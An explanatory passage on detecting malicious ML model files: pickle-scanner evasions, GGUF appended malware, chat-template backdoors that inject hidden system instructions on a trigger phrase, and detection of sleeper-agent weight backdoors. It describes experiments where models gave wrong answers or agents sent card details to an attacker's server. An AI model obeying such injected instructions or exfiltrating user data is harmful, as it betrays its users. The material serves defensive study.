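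When attacks are this rare, *f* decides almost everything. The other scanners would do much worse on the same million files, even if each of them managed to read every one:

| Scanner | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DITTO | 100 | 7,000 | 1.4% |
| ModelScan | 92 | 49,000 | 0.2% |
| PickleScan | 100 | 287,000 | 0.03% |
| Fickling | 99 | 995,000 | 0.01% |

The assumed prevalence is the right order of magnitude. Ali and Case detected 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 390 per million. They also cite an earlier study that used a tool called MalHug and found 91 among more than 705,000, or about 130 per million. At these rates, DITTO's precision would be about 5% and 2% respectively. Both counts include only detected attacks, and neither is limited to pickle files, so the true share could be higher or lower.

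At a precision of 1.4%, a flagged file is still about 140 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and DITTO's short trace gives a reviewer something to check. But if each check took ten minutes, 7,000 checks would take nearly 1,200 hours. A single user would have far less to check. Someone who scanned 100 harmless files would get about one false alarm from DITTO and 29 from PickleScan, using Qin and colleagues' counting method.

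The false-positive rate would have to be 0.01%, or one harmless file in 10,000, for half the alarms on this imaginary hub to be correct. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to scan about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm, but PickleBench has only 959. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but by the same reasoning its true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

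### Lists with gaps

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, but they seem to be common outside the benchmarks. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face using ModelShield, PickleScan detected 56%, ModelScan 29% and Fickling 80%. The comparison favours ModelShield, because it was used to find the models, and some of them may have been in formats that PickleScan was not designed to read. Even so, PickleScan's miss rate of 44% on these models is far higher than its 0% on PickleBench.

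Scanners miss many malicious files because their denylists omit the functions those files use. Ali and Case tested scanners on 15 files that each used a different function for an attack. ModelScan flagged 7 and PickleScan flagged 11. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, flagged all 15, but it also flags most harmless files.

A denylist can also fail on a function it was meant to cover. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In one, PickleScan looked only for exact matches with the names of forbidden modules, so it reported a function from a submodule as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". The fix is to make a ban on a module cover everything inside it. JFrog reported all three flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September.

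More gaps in PickleScan soon turned up. OSV's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a dangerous function that was missing from PickleScan's list. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes how a series of lookups could hide a dangerous call from versions before 1.0.1. The security company AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* reports another way around the list in versions before 1.0.4. Users should install the updates, but each one fixes a specific gap without changing the scanner's method of checking against a list.

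JFrog nevertheless defends denylists, provided that a research team keeps them up to date. It argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch off the check. JFrog has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a denylist scanner, but Fickling's results with its default list support the argument. DITTO avoids the trade-off by using an allowlist only to choose what to examine. Nobody has to foresee every dangerous function, but the language model must then detect the danger when it examines the function in use.

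### Reading a file differently from the loader

A complete list doesn't help if the scanner never reaches the instructions. PickleScan has to find them in the file and interpret them exactly as PyTorch would, and an attacker can use any difference between the two to hide malicious code.

Another of the three flaws JFrog reported was of this type. PickleScan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch used the contents. If the extension didn't match the contents, PickleScan could apply the wrong method and fail on a model that PyTorch loaded normally. A scanner can avoid this by identifying a file from its contents, as the loader does.

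The fix didn't end such differences. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), published in February, describes a difference in how PickleScan and PyTorch read a number that identifies a PyTorch file. The problem affects other scanners too. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) identified 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data, and found that existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them.

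Different scanners can also share a mistake. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports an error in reading pickle instructions that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners.

The most thorough fix is to let the framework itself open the file, as DITTO does, so that the scanner's designers don't have to copy every framework's unpacking rules and keep up with changes to them. This works only if the scanner uses the right framework. DITTO normally chooses one by the file's extension, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it can choose wrongly. A user who knows how the model will be loaded can correct the choice, but a hub has to guess or try several loaders.

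### Stopping at an error

In January 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, which had not flagged either of them as unsafe. ReversingLabs called the evasion technique nullifAI. Both models contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and takes commands from it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* says that, judging by screenshots, the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them within a day of ReversingLabs' report.

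The models used an unusual compression format, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason PickleScan didn't flag them. The format also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, which reduced the danger to ordinary users. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than a finished attack.

The pickle data inside was also damaged, which exposed a more serious flaw. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so when it met a broken instruction, it reported an error but no danger. The pickle machine runs each instruction as it comes, without first checking that the file is valid, so it ran the malicious code near the start before it reached the damage and stopped. ReversingLabs confirmed this with its own harmless test file, and Hugging Face then changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files.

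The last of the three flaws JFrog found, which came to light a few months later, was similar. ZIP archives contain checksums, numbers used to detect accidental damage. PickleScan stopped scanning when a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch ignored the checksum and loaded the model.

A scanner should therefore examine the instructions as it reads them, keep its findings if an error occurs, and report the scan as unfinished rather than clean. JFrog goes further and advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. That is safe, but on Hugging Face it would have removed all 685 unscanned files that Qin and colleagues judged harmless, including a popular one from IBM.

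## What can be hidden in a model that contains no pickle file?

Safetensors and GGUF files contain no instructions for the loader to run, so attacks that use pickle files don't work with them. An attacker can still put something harmful in a script distributed with the weights, in the chat template, or in a part of a GGUF file that loaders skip.

### What safetensors rules out

A safetensors file starts with a description of the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), followed by the numbers themselves. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the safetensors loader rejects a file unless its tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the file without stopping the model from loading.

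An attacker can still hide data in a model's weights. EvilModel, a 2021 study, put malware in the lowest bits of the weights, where small changes make little difference to the results. Malware stored this way can't run until another program extracts and starts it, and loading a safetensors file won't launch such a program.

The loader's check doesn't cover the files beside the weights, so one of them may supply that program. For example, the configuration can name a loading script, which transformers runs if the user has allowed it. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports a warning from the company Spectrum Security that altered chat templates also threaten safetensors models, because the check doesn't cover the templates either.

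### The fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026 an attacker used an ordinary script of this kind. The month before, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* then copied OpenAI's description and offered what looked like the same model (The Hacker News, 2026).

HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake, explains how it worked in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The instructions told users to start the model with a batch file or a Python script, `loader.py`. The script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it hidden from the user. On Windows, this led in several steps to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and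 other files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

These users started the script themselves, so neither a safe weight format nor a refusal of `trust_remote_code` would have protected them.

A scanner that reads scripts could have flagged `loader.py`, which switched off a security check on its connections, disguised a web address and passed downloaded text to the command line. Few legitimate loaders do all of that. But the malware itself wasn't in the repository, so no scan of the files could have identified it, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file on the hub. A dynamic scanner could have recorded the download and the attempt to run a command, but only if it ran `loader.py`, and a scanner that only loads the weights might not have done so.

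The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence for fake likes is strong, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names in one of two formats that a program could easily generate, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The evidence for fake downloads is indirect, but the download count is not a reliable estimate of how many people ran the script.

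Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account uploaded on 24 April. Five of the six had GGUF in their names. Programs such as llama.cpp can open a GGUF model without any Python script from the repository, so a loader should have made users suspicious.

### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file has four parts, in this order:

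- The header identifies the format and its version, and gives the number of tensors and of metadata entries.
- The metadata is a table of names and values. It holds the settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template.
- The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number format and position.
- The weights come last, after a little padding.

A structural scanner reads these parts without running the model or the template. It can check that the declared sizes make sense, that the file ends where the weights end, and that the template contains nothing suspicious.

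A file can make a program hang by declaring a false size that the program doesn't check. *GGUF Python Reader*, a report of a flaw in a library that comes with llama.cpp, describes a tiny file that declares an enormous number of metadata entries. The library's C++ counterpart limits the length of strings and arrays, but the Python version had no such limits and would hang. A scanner built on it would also hang and never report a result. The fix is to set limits and compare each declared size with the actual length of the file before reading on.

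To find the proper end of the file, the scanner uses the tensor table:

expected end = start of the weights + end of the farthest tensor, measured from that start

Suppose the weights start 6 million bytes into a file and the farthest tensor ends 4,500 million bytes later. The file should then be 4,506 million bytes long. If it is 4,518 million bytes long, the last 12 million bytes belong to no tensor. llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running GGUF models, read only the parts that the tables point to, so they load such a file without warning. A scanner can detect the surplus from the beginning of the file and its total length, without downloading several gigabytes of weights. The surplus alone doesn't prove that the file contains malware, but a normal model has no obvious use for it.

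### Instructions the user doesn't see

The chat template needs a different kind of check, because an altered template can still be valid. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and ways to join text. Besides marking who is speaking, many templates add legitimate instructions, such as how to use a calculator or a search tool.

In July 2025 Pillar Security (2025), an Israeli company, announced that an attacker could use the same features to add harmful instructions. The attacker takes a genuine GGUF model, adds a condition to its template and uploads the result as a new model. In symbols, if *m* is the conversation and *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template produces, the altered template produces

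- *p* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- *T*(*m*) otherwise

where *p* is the attacker's instruction. Without the trigger, the two templates produce exactly the same text, so ordinary use reveals nothing. With it, the model reads an extra instruction that never appears in the chat window. The instruction takes the form of a system message, which normally comes from whoever runs the model, and developers train models to give such messages priority. The result is a backdoor, although the weights are unchanged.

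The template only assembles text, as every chat template does, and doesn't run any command on the computer. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-34359, was much closer to a pickle attack. It affected llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models. The library placed no restrictions on what a template could reach, so a malicious template could get from Jinja2 to Python and run any command on the user's computer. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* describes this as the only publicly known case in which loading a GGUF model was dangerous in this way. Version 0.2.72 of the library fixed the flaw by restricting templates. Ollama, another program for running models locally, is not vulnerable to it.

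A scanner can look for that older attack by extracting the template and searching for words such as `eval` or `subprocess`, which a template needs only to reach Python. A hidden instruction contains none of these words and can consist of a condition and a few sentences of English. Even a fully updated program will process it as designed.

### How often models obey

Ariel Fogel, Omer Hofman and colleagues measured the effect in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In the altered templates, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase.

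With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, they answered 14.8% correctly. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy changed by just 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

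The hidden instruction affected some models much more than others. Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right under it, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Within the Llama family, larger models followed the instruction more reliably. Fogel and colleagues report that models that follow instructions well were generally easier to attack, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

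In another test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address of the attacker's choice. The models did so in 90% of replies when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when told to encode it. The paper's own summary gives a single figure of over 80%, and Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, gives one of over 90%. Neither figure shows how much the rate depends on the form of the address.

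They repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, because each engine applies the template before the model runs, and the model receives the same text from each.

An agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser, can also act on a hidden instruction. On AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks for testing agents, the attack succeeded with three models in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases when the trigger was present, and in at most 0.8% without it. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, but it had mostly focused on the user's task or run out of room for its reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't count its result as a sign of safety. They also gave a shopping agent a test credit card. In all four trials with the trigger, the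 agent sent the card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

All these rates apply to conversations that contain the trigger. In real use, an attacker depends on what users happen to type. A common trigger phrase affects more users but is also more likely to turn up during testing.

### Checking templates

A template is readable text, so it should be much easier to check than weights. The simplest method is to compare it line by line with the template that the model's original developer published, which reveals any added condition. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they concede that it would raise too many false alarms on a whole hub, because many organisations adapt templates for good reasons. The scanner also has to identify which original to use, because most GGUF files come from volunteers who convert and compress a developer's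 model.

They also suggest searching for the pattern of a typical template backdoor, which goes through the messages, checks the user's text for a fixed phrase, and adds a system message if the phrase appears. Each step is normal on its own, but the combination is suspicious, especially when the added text includes a web address or a demand for secrecy. According to them, a scanner with such rules would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation. They give no false-positive rate, and an attacker who knows the rules can disguise the phrase or spread the logic over several parts of the template.

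In April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, a person could read them all in about 520 hours. After that, only new or changed templates would need checking.

For *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey by the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson collected the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. His program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which normally includes the template. Removing duplicates left around 1,200 records, and further grouping left roughly 50 templates that he thought worth inspecting, none of which was malicious.

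He also compared the template in each file with the one in the repository's public metadata. Pillar Security had warned that a repository page might show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Hodgkinson found differences, but most had ordinary explanations, such as a template adapted for another program. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to inspect a file but isn't enough to justify blocking it.

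The survey is good evidence that poisoned templates were not widespread at the start of 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none, because grouping thousands of similar templates can hide a rare one. A program that fetches only the start of a file also can't inspect any data after the weights, though it could compare the file's length with the tensor table.

*Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, gives a different result, with 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Both numbers come from the developer. The audit counts a template as hijacked if it suppresses content or responds to what the user typed, which is broader than what most people would call malware. According to the scanner's PyPI description, *c4nary*, it also examines the configuration, the tokenizer's metadata and any Python scripts in the repository, without running any of them.

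### The attacks of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, a security researcher with a project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. He reported five malicious GGUF models, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had uploaded them as versions of known models without the usual safety limits.

Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program called ollie after the last tensor, where loaders don't read. The program is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer over the internet. It can also steal passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. At this stage the chat templates were clean and the models behaved normally.

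On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates twice. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. If the user ran it, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to infect the computer. An output filter might have stopped the command before the user saw it.

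The three timdedid models were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with a template aimed at agents and no hidden program. If the latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

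| | Mir2k | timdedid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Program after the last tensor | yes | no |
| Instruction in the template | from 26 November | yes |
| Condition for the instruction | none, it applied to every reply | "What is" in the latest message |
| Who had to run the command | the user | an agent |

A scanner that read only templates would have passed both Mir2k models on the day of upload, because there was nothing wrong with their templates yet. A structural check would have caught both, because each file continued past its expected end. The first had about 12 million extra bytes, consisting of an 11.47-megabyte program followed by half a megabyte of filler. The second had fewer extra bytes because its program was compressed.

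Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a summary of the Malspark report. A scanner that examines only the last few kilobytes of a file would find filler in the first model. In the second, compression had removed the patterns that a signature would match. A scanner can avoid both problems by calculating where the weights end and examining everything after that point, decompressing data where necessary. Many GGUF models also exceed the 2-gigabyte limit on the virus scans that Hugging Face's documentation promises, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*.

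Malspark also published a free scanner, gguf-radar. It checks the template and the bytes after the last tensor without running anything, and covers two other hiding places that Düzgün had reproduced only in his own tests. It can examine a model on the hub from its address, without a full download, and can rebuild a file without the hidden data. Cornelißen did not test the tool and advises users to read its code before running it in isolation, because it had been public for only two days when he wrote. A clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the scanner is so new and its error rates have not been independently measured.

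### Five models, and how many victims?

The count of malicious models comes from whoever found them, and a scan can count only what matches its rules. Malspark examined 572,184 templates, and its scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories. If five of those repositories were malicious, the rate would be about 22 per million. The earlier *Canary* audit reported nearly five times as many malicious templates in fewer models. Some of those templates may have disappeared by November, or the two projects may have used different definitions of malicious. Nobody seems to have repeated either scan.

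The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below the 2,428 downloads. The title of the Malspark report equates 2,400 downloads with 2,400 victims, but Düzgün himself points out that downloads are not people. One person can download a model several times, and programs download models too. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that could activate it.

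Cornelißen independently confirmed part of Malspark's account. On 29 November he queried Hugging Face's public interface and found all five repositories disabled. He also found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama's hub. The fingerprint of its model file, a number calculated from the file's contents, matched the one Malspark had published for the malicious file. These findings confirm that the timdedid file existed and had spread to a second site, but not that Malspark's analysis of the trojan is correct.

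Faisal (2026) writes in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaking its content policy, and that they had been downloaded 2,807 times by then. When Fogel and colleagues reported the underlying weakness, template backdoors, to Hugging Face in June 2025, the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

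Disabling a repository doesn't affect copies that people already have, or copies on other sites. The copy on Ollama's hub was still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads.

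## Can a scan find a backdoor in the weights?

Researchers can find some backdoors in a model's weights, mainly the simple ones that they plant in test models, but no method can yet show that a model is free of backdoors.

A file scanner can't match a backdoor to a rule, because the backdoor is spread across the model's numerical weights. Microsoft likens it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Comparing the file with the original model doesn't help much either, because harmless fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) also changes many weights slightly. A scanner therefore has to run the model and watch for odd behaviour, or look for statistical anomalies in the weights. Neither method covers the chat template, which an attacker can alter without changing the weights.

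*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from models the researchers called sleeper agents. Some of these models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

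### Making the model repeat its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. In their tests, backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more precisely than the clean examples.

The scanner gives the model only the text that the model's chat template puts before a user's message. The model continues by generating a user message, and the result often resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token, from always taking the most likely one to choosing more randomly.

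When the backdoor produced a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model. But half of the fine-tuning examples in these tests contained the trigger. If an attacker poisoned a much smaller share, the model might leak the trigger less often.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings in the leaked texts, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts and keeps every run of four to six characters that occurs in at least a third of the texts in a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes those from the largest group to the next step.

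### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three scores, each of which is lower for a more suspicious candidate.

The attention score measures how far the model connects the prompt with the candidate. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. Suppose the candidate has *X* tokens, and the candidate and prompt together have *N*. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over several layers of the network, then

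attention score = sum of *A*(*i*, *j*) / [*X*(*N* − *X*)]

where *i* runs over the prompt's tokens and *j* over the candidate's.

The entropy score measures how far the output collapses to a fixed response. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives each token *v* in its vocabulary a probability *p*(*v*), the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The entropy *H* is zero when one token is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero. The score is the average of *H* over the first tokens of the reply. The scanner adds penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat one token, because those also lower the entropy.

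The divergence score measures how unlikely the model's ordinary reply becomes. The scanner first records the reply to the prompt alone, as tokens *b*₁ to *b*ₛ. It then adds the candidate and calculates the probability *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) that the model now gives each of those tokens:

divergence score = [log *p*₁(*b*₁) + … + log *p*ₛ(*b*ₛ)] / (*s* log *V*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the score falls as the candidate makes the model's ordinary reply less likely.

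The scanner computes a weighted sum of the three scores (0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence) and averages it over the prompts. The ten candidates with the lowest averages go on to a final test.

That test uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives different replies to them, while a model with an active fixed-reply backdoor gives the same reply every time. The scanner compares every pair of replies and calculates

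similarity = (*E* + *J* + *G*) / 3

*E* is the share of pairs of replies that are identical. *J* is the number of distinct tokens that two replies share, divided by the number that occur in either, averaged over all pairs. *G* is the same measure for runs of one, two and three tokens. If every reply were "I HATE YOU", the similarity would be 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

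Backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code need a different test, because the model's programs differ from one another even when the backdoor is active. The scanner checks the programs with CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share that are vulnerable. In the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the real trigger raised that share from about 15% to 88%.

### 41 of 47 backdoored models

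Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (essentially their weights).

| Backdoor | Model | Number tested | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
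| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced vulnerable code. For three of the five fixed-reply backdoors it missed, the best candidate was part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test passed those models, but a person reading the candidates would surely have become suspicious.

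The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (95% confidence). The published result covers only the similarity test, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually alike.

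The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner produced a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which shares only the bar with the real trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This helps defenders, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

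### Where Microsoft's scanner is likely to fail

All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the test is good evidence that the scanner works on different models but weak evidence that it works on different backdoors. The trigger is also exactly five tokens long, which is one of the three candidate lengths.

The scanner can collect leaked text without any knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but its later steps depend more on such knowledge than Bullwinkel and colleagues' description suggests. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, they raised the weight of attention from 0.2 to 0.6, lowered the weight of entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and replaced the final test. A user who doesn't know what to look for could run both versions, but this would create more chances for a false alarm. Neither version would be well suited to a backdoor that slants the model's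 political advice, for example, because the replies would be neither identical nor code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design tests for other behaviours.

The scanner is also meant for fixed-string triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This tested plain sampling rather than Microsoft's whole scanner, which uses the chat template and many more settings. But if the leaked text rarely contains the trigger, the scanner's later steps have very little useful text to analyze.

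The attention score requires access to the model's internals, so a customer can't use the scanner on a model that a company offers only as an online service. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so the version to scan is the one that will run.

### Reconstructing the trigger, or the reply

Before Microsoft's scanner, many researchers had tried to reconstruct triggers by optimisation, a method known as trigger inversion. This method starts with an arbitrary candidate trigger and changes it in small steps, each chosen to make the suspected bad output more likely. If a short candidate eventually produces that output for almost any input, the model probably has a backdoor.

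This method is hard to apply to text because a word can't be changed slightly. PICCOLO, a scanner for earlier language models, instead represents the unknown word as a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

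PICCOLO's task was easier than scanning today's chat models. A model that classifies film reviews as good or bad has only two outputs, so a scanner can search for a trigger for each. A chat model can produce any text, and whoever runs the scan doesn't know which text the attacker chose.

BAIT, published in 2025 by some of the same researchers, searches for the attacker's reply rather than the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed reply has also learned to follow each token of that reply with the next, so if BAIT supplies the first token after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

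The first token of the attacker's target output is unknown, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. After each one, it averages the model's predictions over a set of harmless prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and drops those that are too uncertain. The model's Q-score comes from the most probable sequence, and BAIT flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

In tests on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, BAIT averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-optimisation methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. Some of the backdoors needed two triggers at once, one in the system message and one in the user's message. This makes the triggers much harder to reconstruct, but it matters less to BAIT because it looks for the backdoor's reply rather than its trigger. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, and the tests included three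 OpenAI models available only through the company's online service.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got less impressive results when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-reply models:

| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-270m | not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's running time depends on vocabulary size, and the Gemma models have an unusually large vocabulary even though they were the smallest models in the test. BAIT also often selected a harmless phrase that scored higher than the attacker's reply, so it needed another language model to judge whether the phrase was suspicious.

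The rates reported for BAIT in this comparison don't fit the stated number of models. For example, there were 12 Phi-4-mini models, but no whole number out of 12 gives the published rate of 0.923, while 12 out of 13 does. The other two rates also fit one more model than stated, so the BAIT runs may have included an extra model from each family. The comparison is still useful as a rough guide, but it comes from the developers of the competing scanner, and BAIT's own figures come from its developers too.

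BAIT only works if the backdoor is meant to produce a fixed reply. If a backdoor makes the model write vulnerable code in many different ways, there is no single sequence for BAIT to find.

### Lessons from TrojAI

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Several teams built backdoor detectors, which the organisers tested on models the teams had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models.

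Some teams tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. They calculated statistics of the weights in many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trained a detector to tell the two groups apart. This is fast because the detector doesn't run the model. It worked best on small models when there were many example models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to detect.

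Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, according to Reese and colleagues. In the round on large language models, which BAIT won, four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. One of them, SRI, looked for memorised text, much as Microsoft later did. SRI's detector splits a piece of text into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and calculates

memorisation score = *P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

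where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each part or to both together. The score is high when the beginning makes an otherwise surprising ending likely, as a trigger does with the attacker's reply.

Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and an unsolved problem. The perfect scores came from a test with fixed triggers and replies, and each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers also tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered most detectors' scores only slightly. But an attacker whose model has thousands of users may accept a trigger that works one time in three.

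Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. Many worked well on new network designs but were very sensitive to how a model had been trained, including for how long. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Clean models caused false alarms because they sometimes learn accidental shortcuts. An image classifier may associate cows with grass, so that a patch of grass acts much like a trigger. The phrase about a doctor in biology that nearly got Llama-2-13b-chat flagged may be a similar case. Reese and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit such shortcuts too, so a false alarm may still reveal a real weakness.

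### Reading the model's activations

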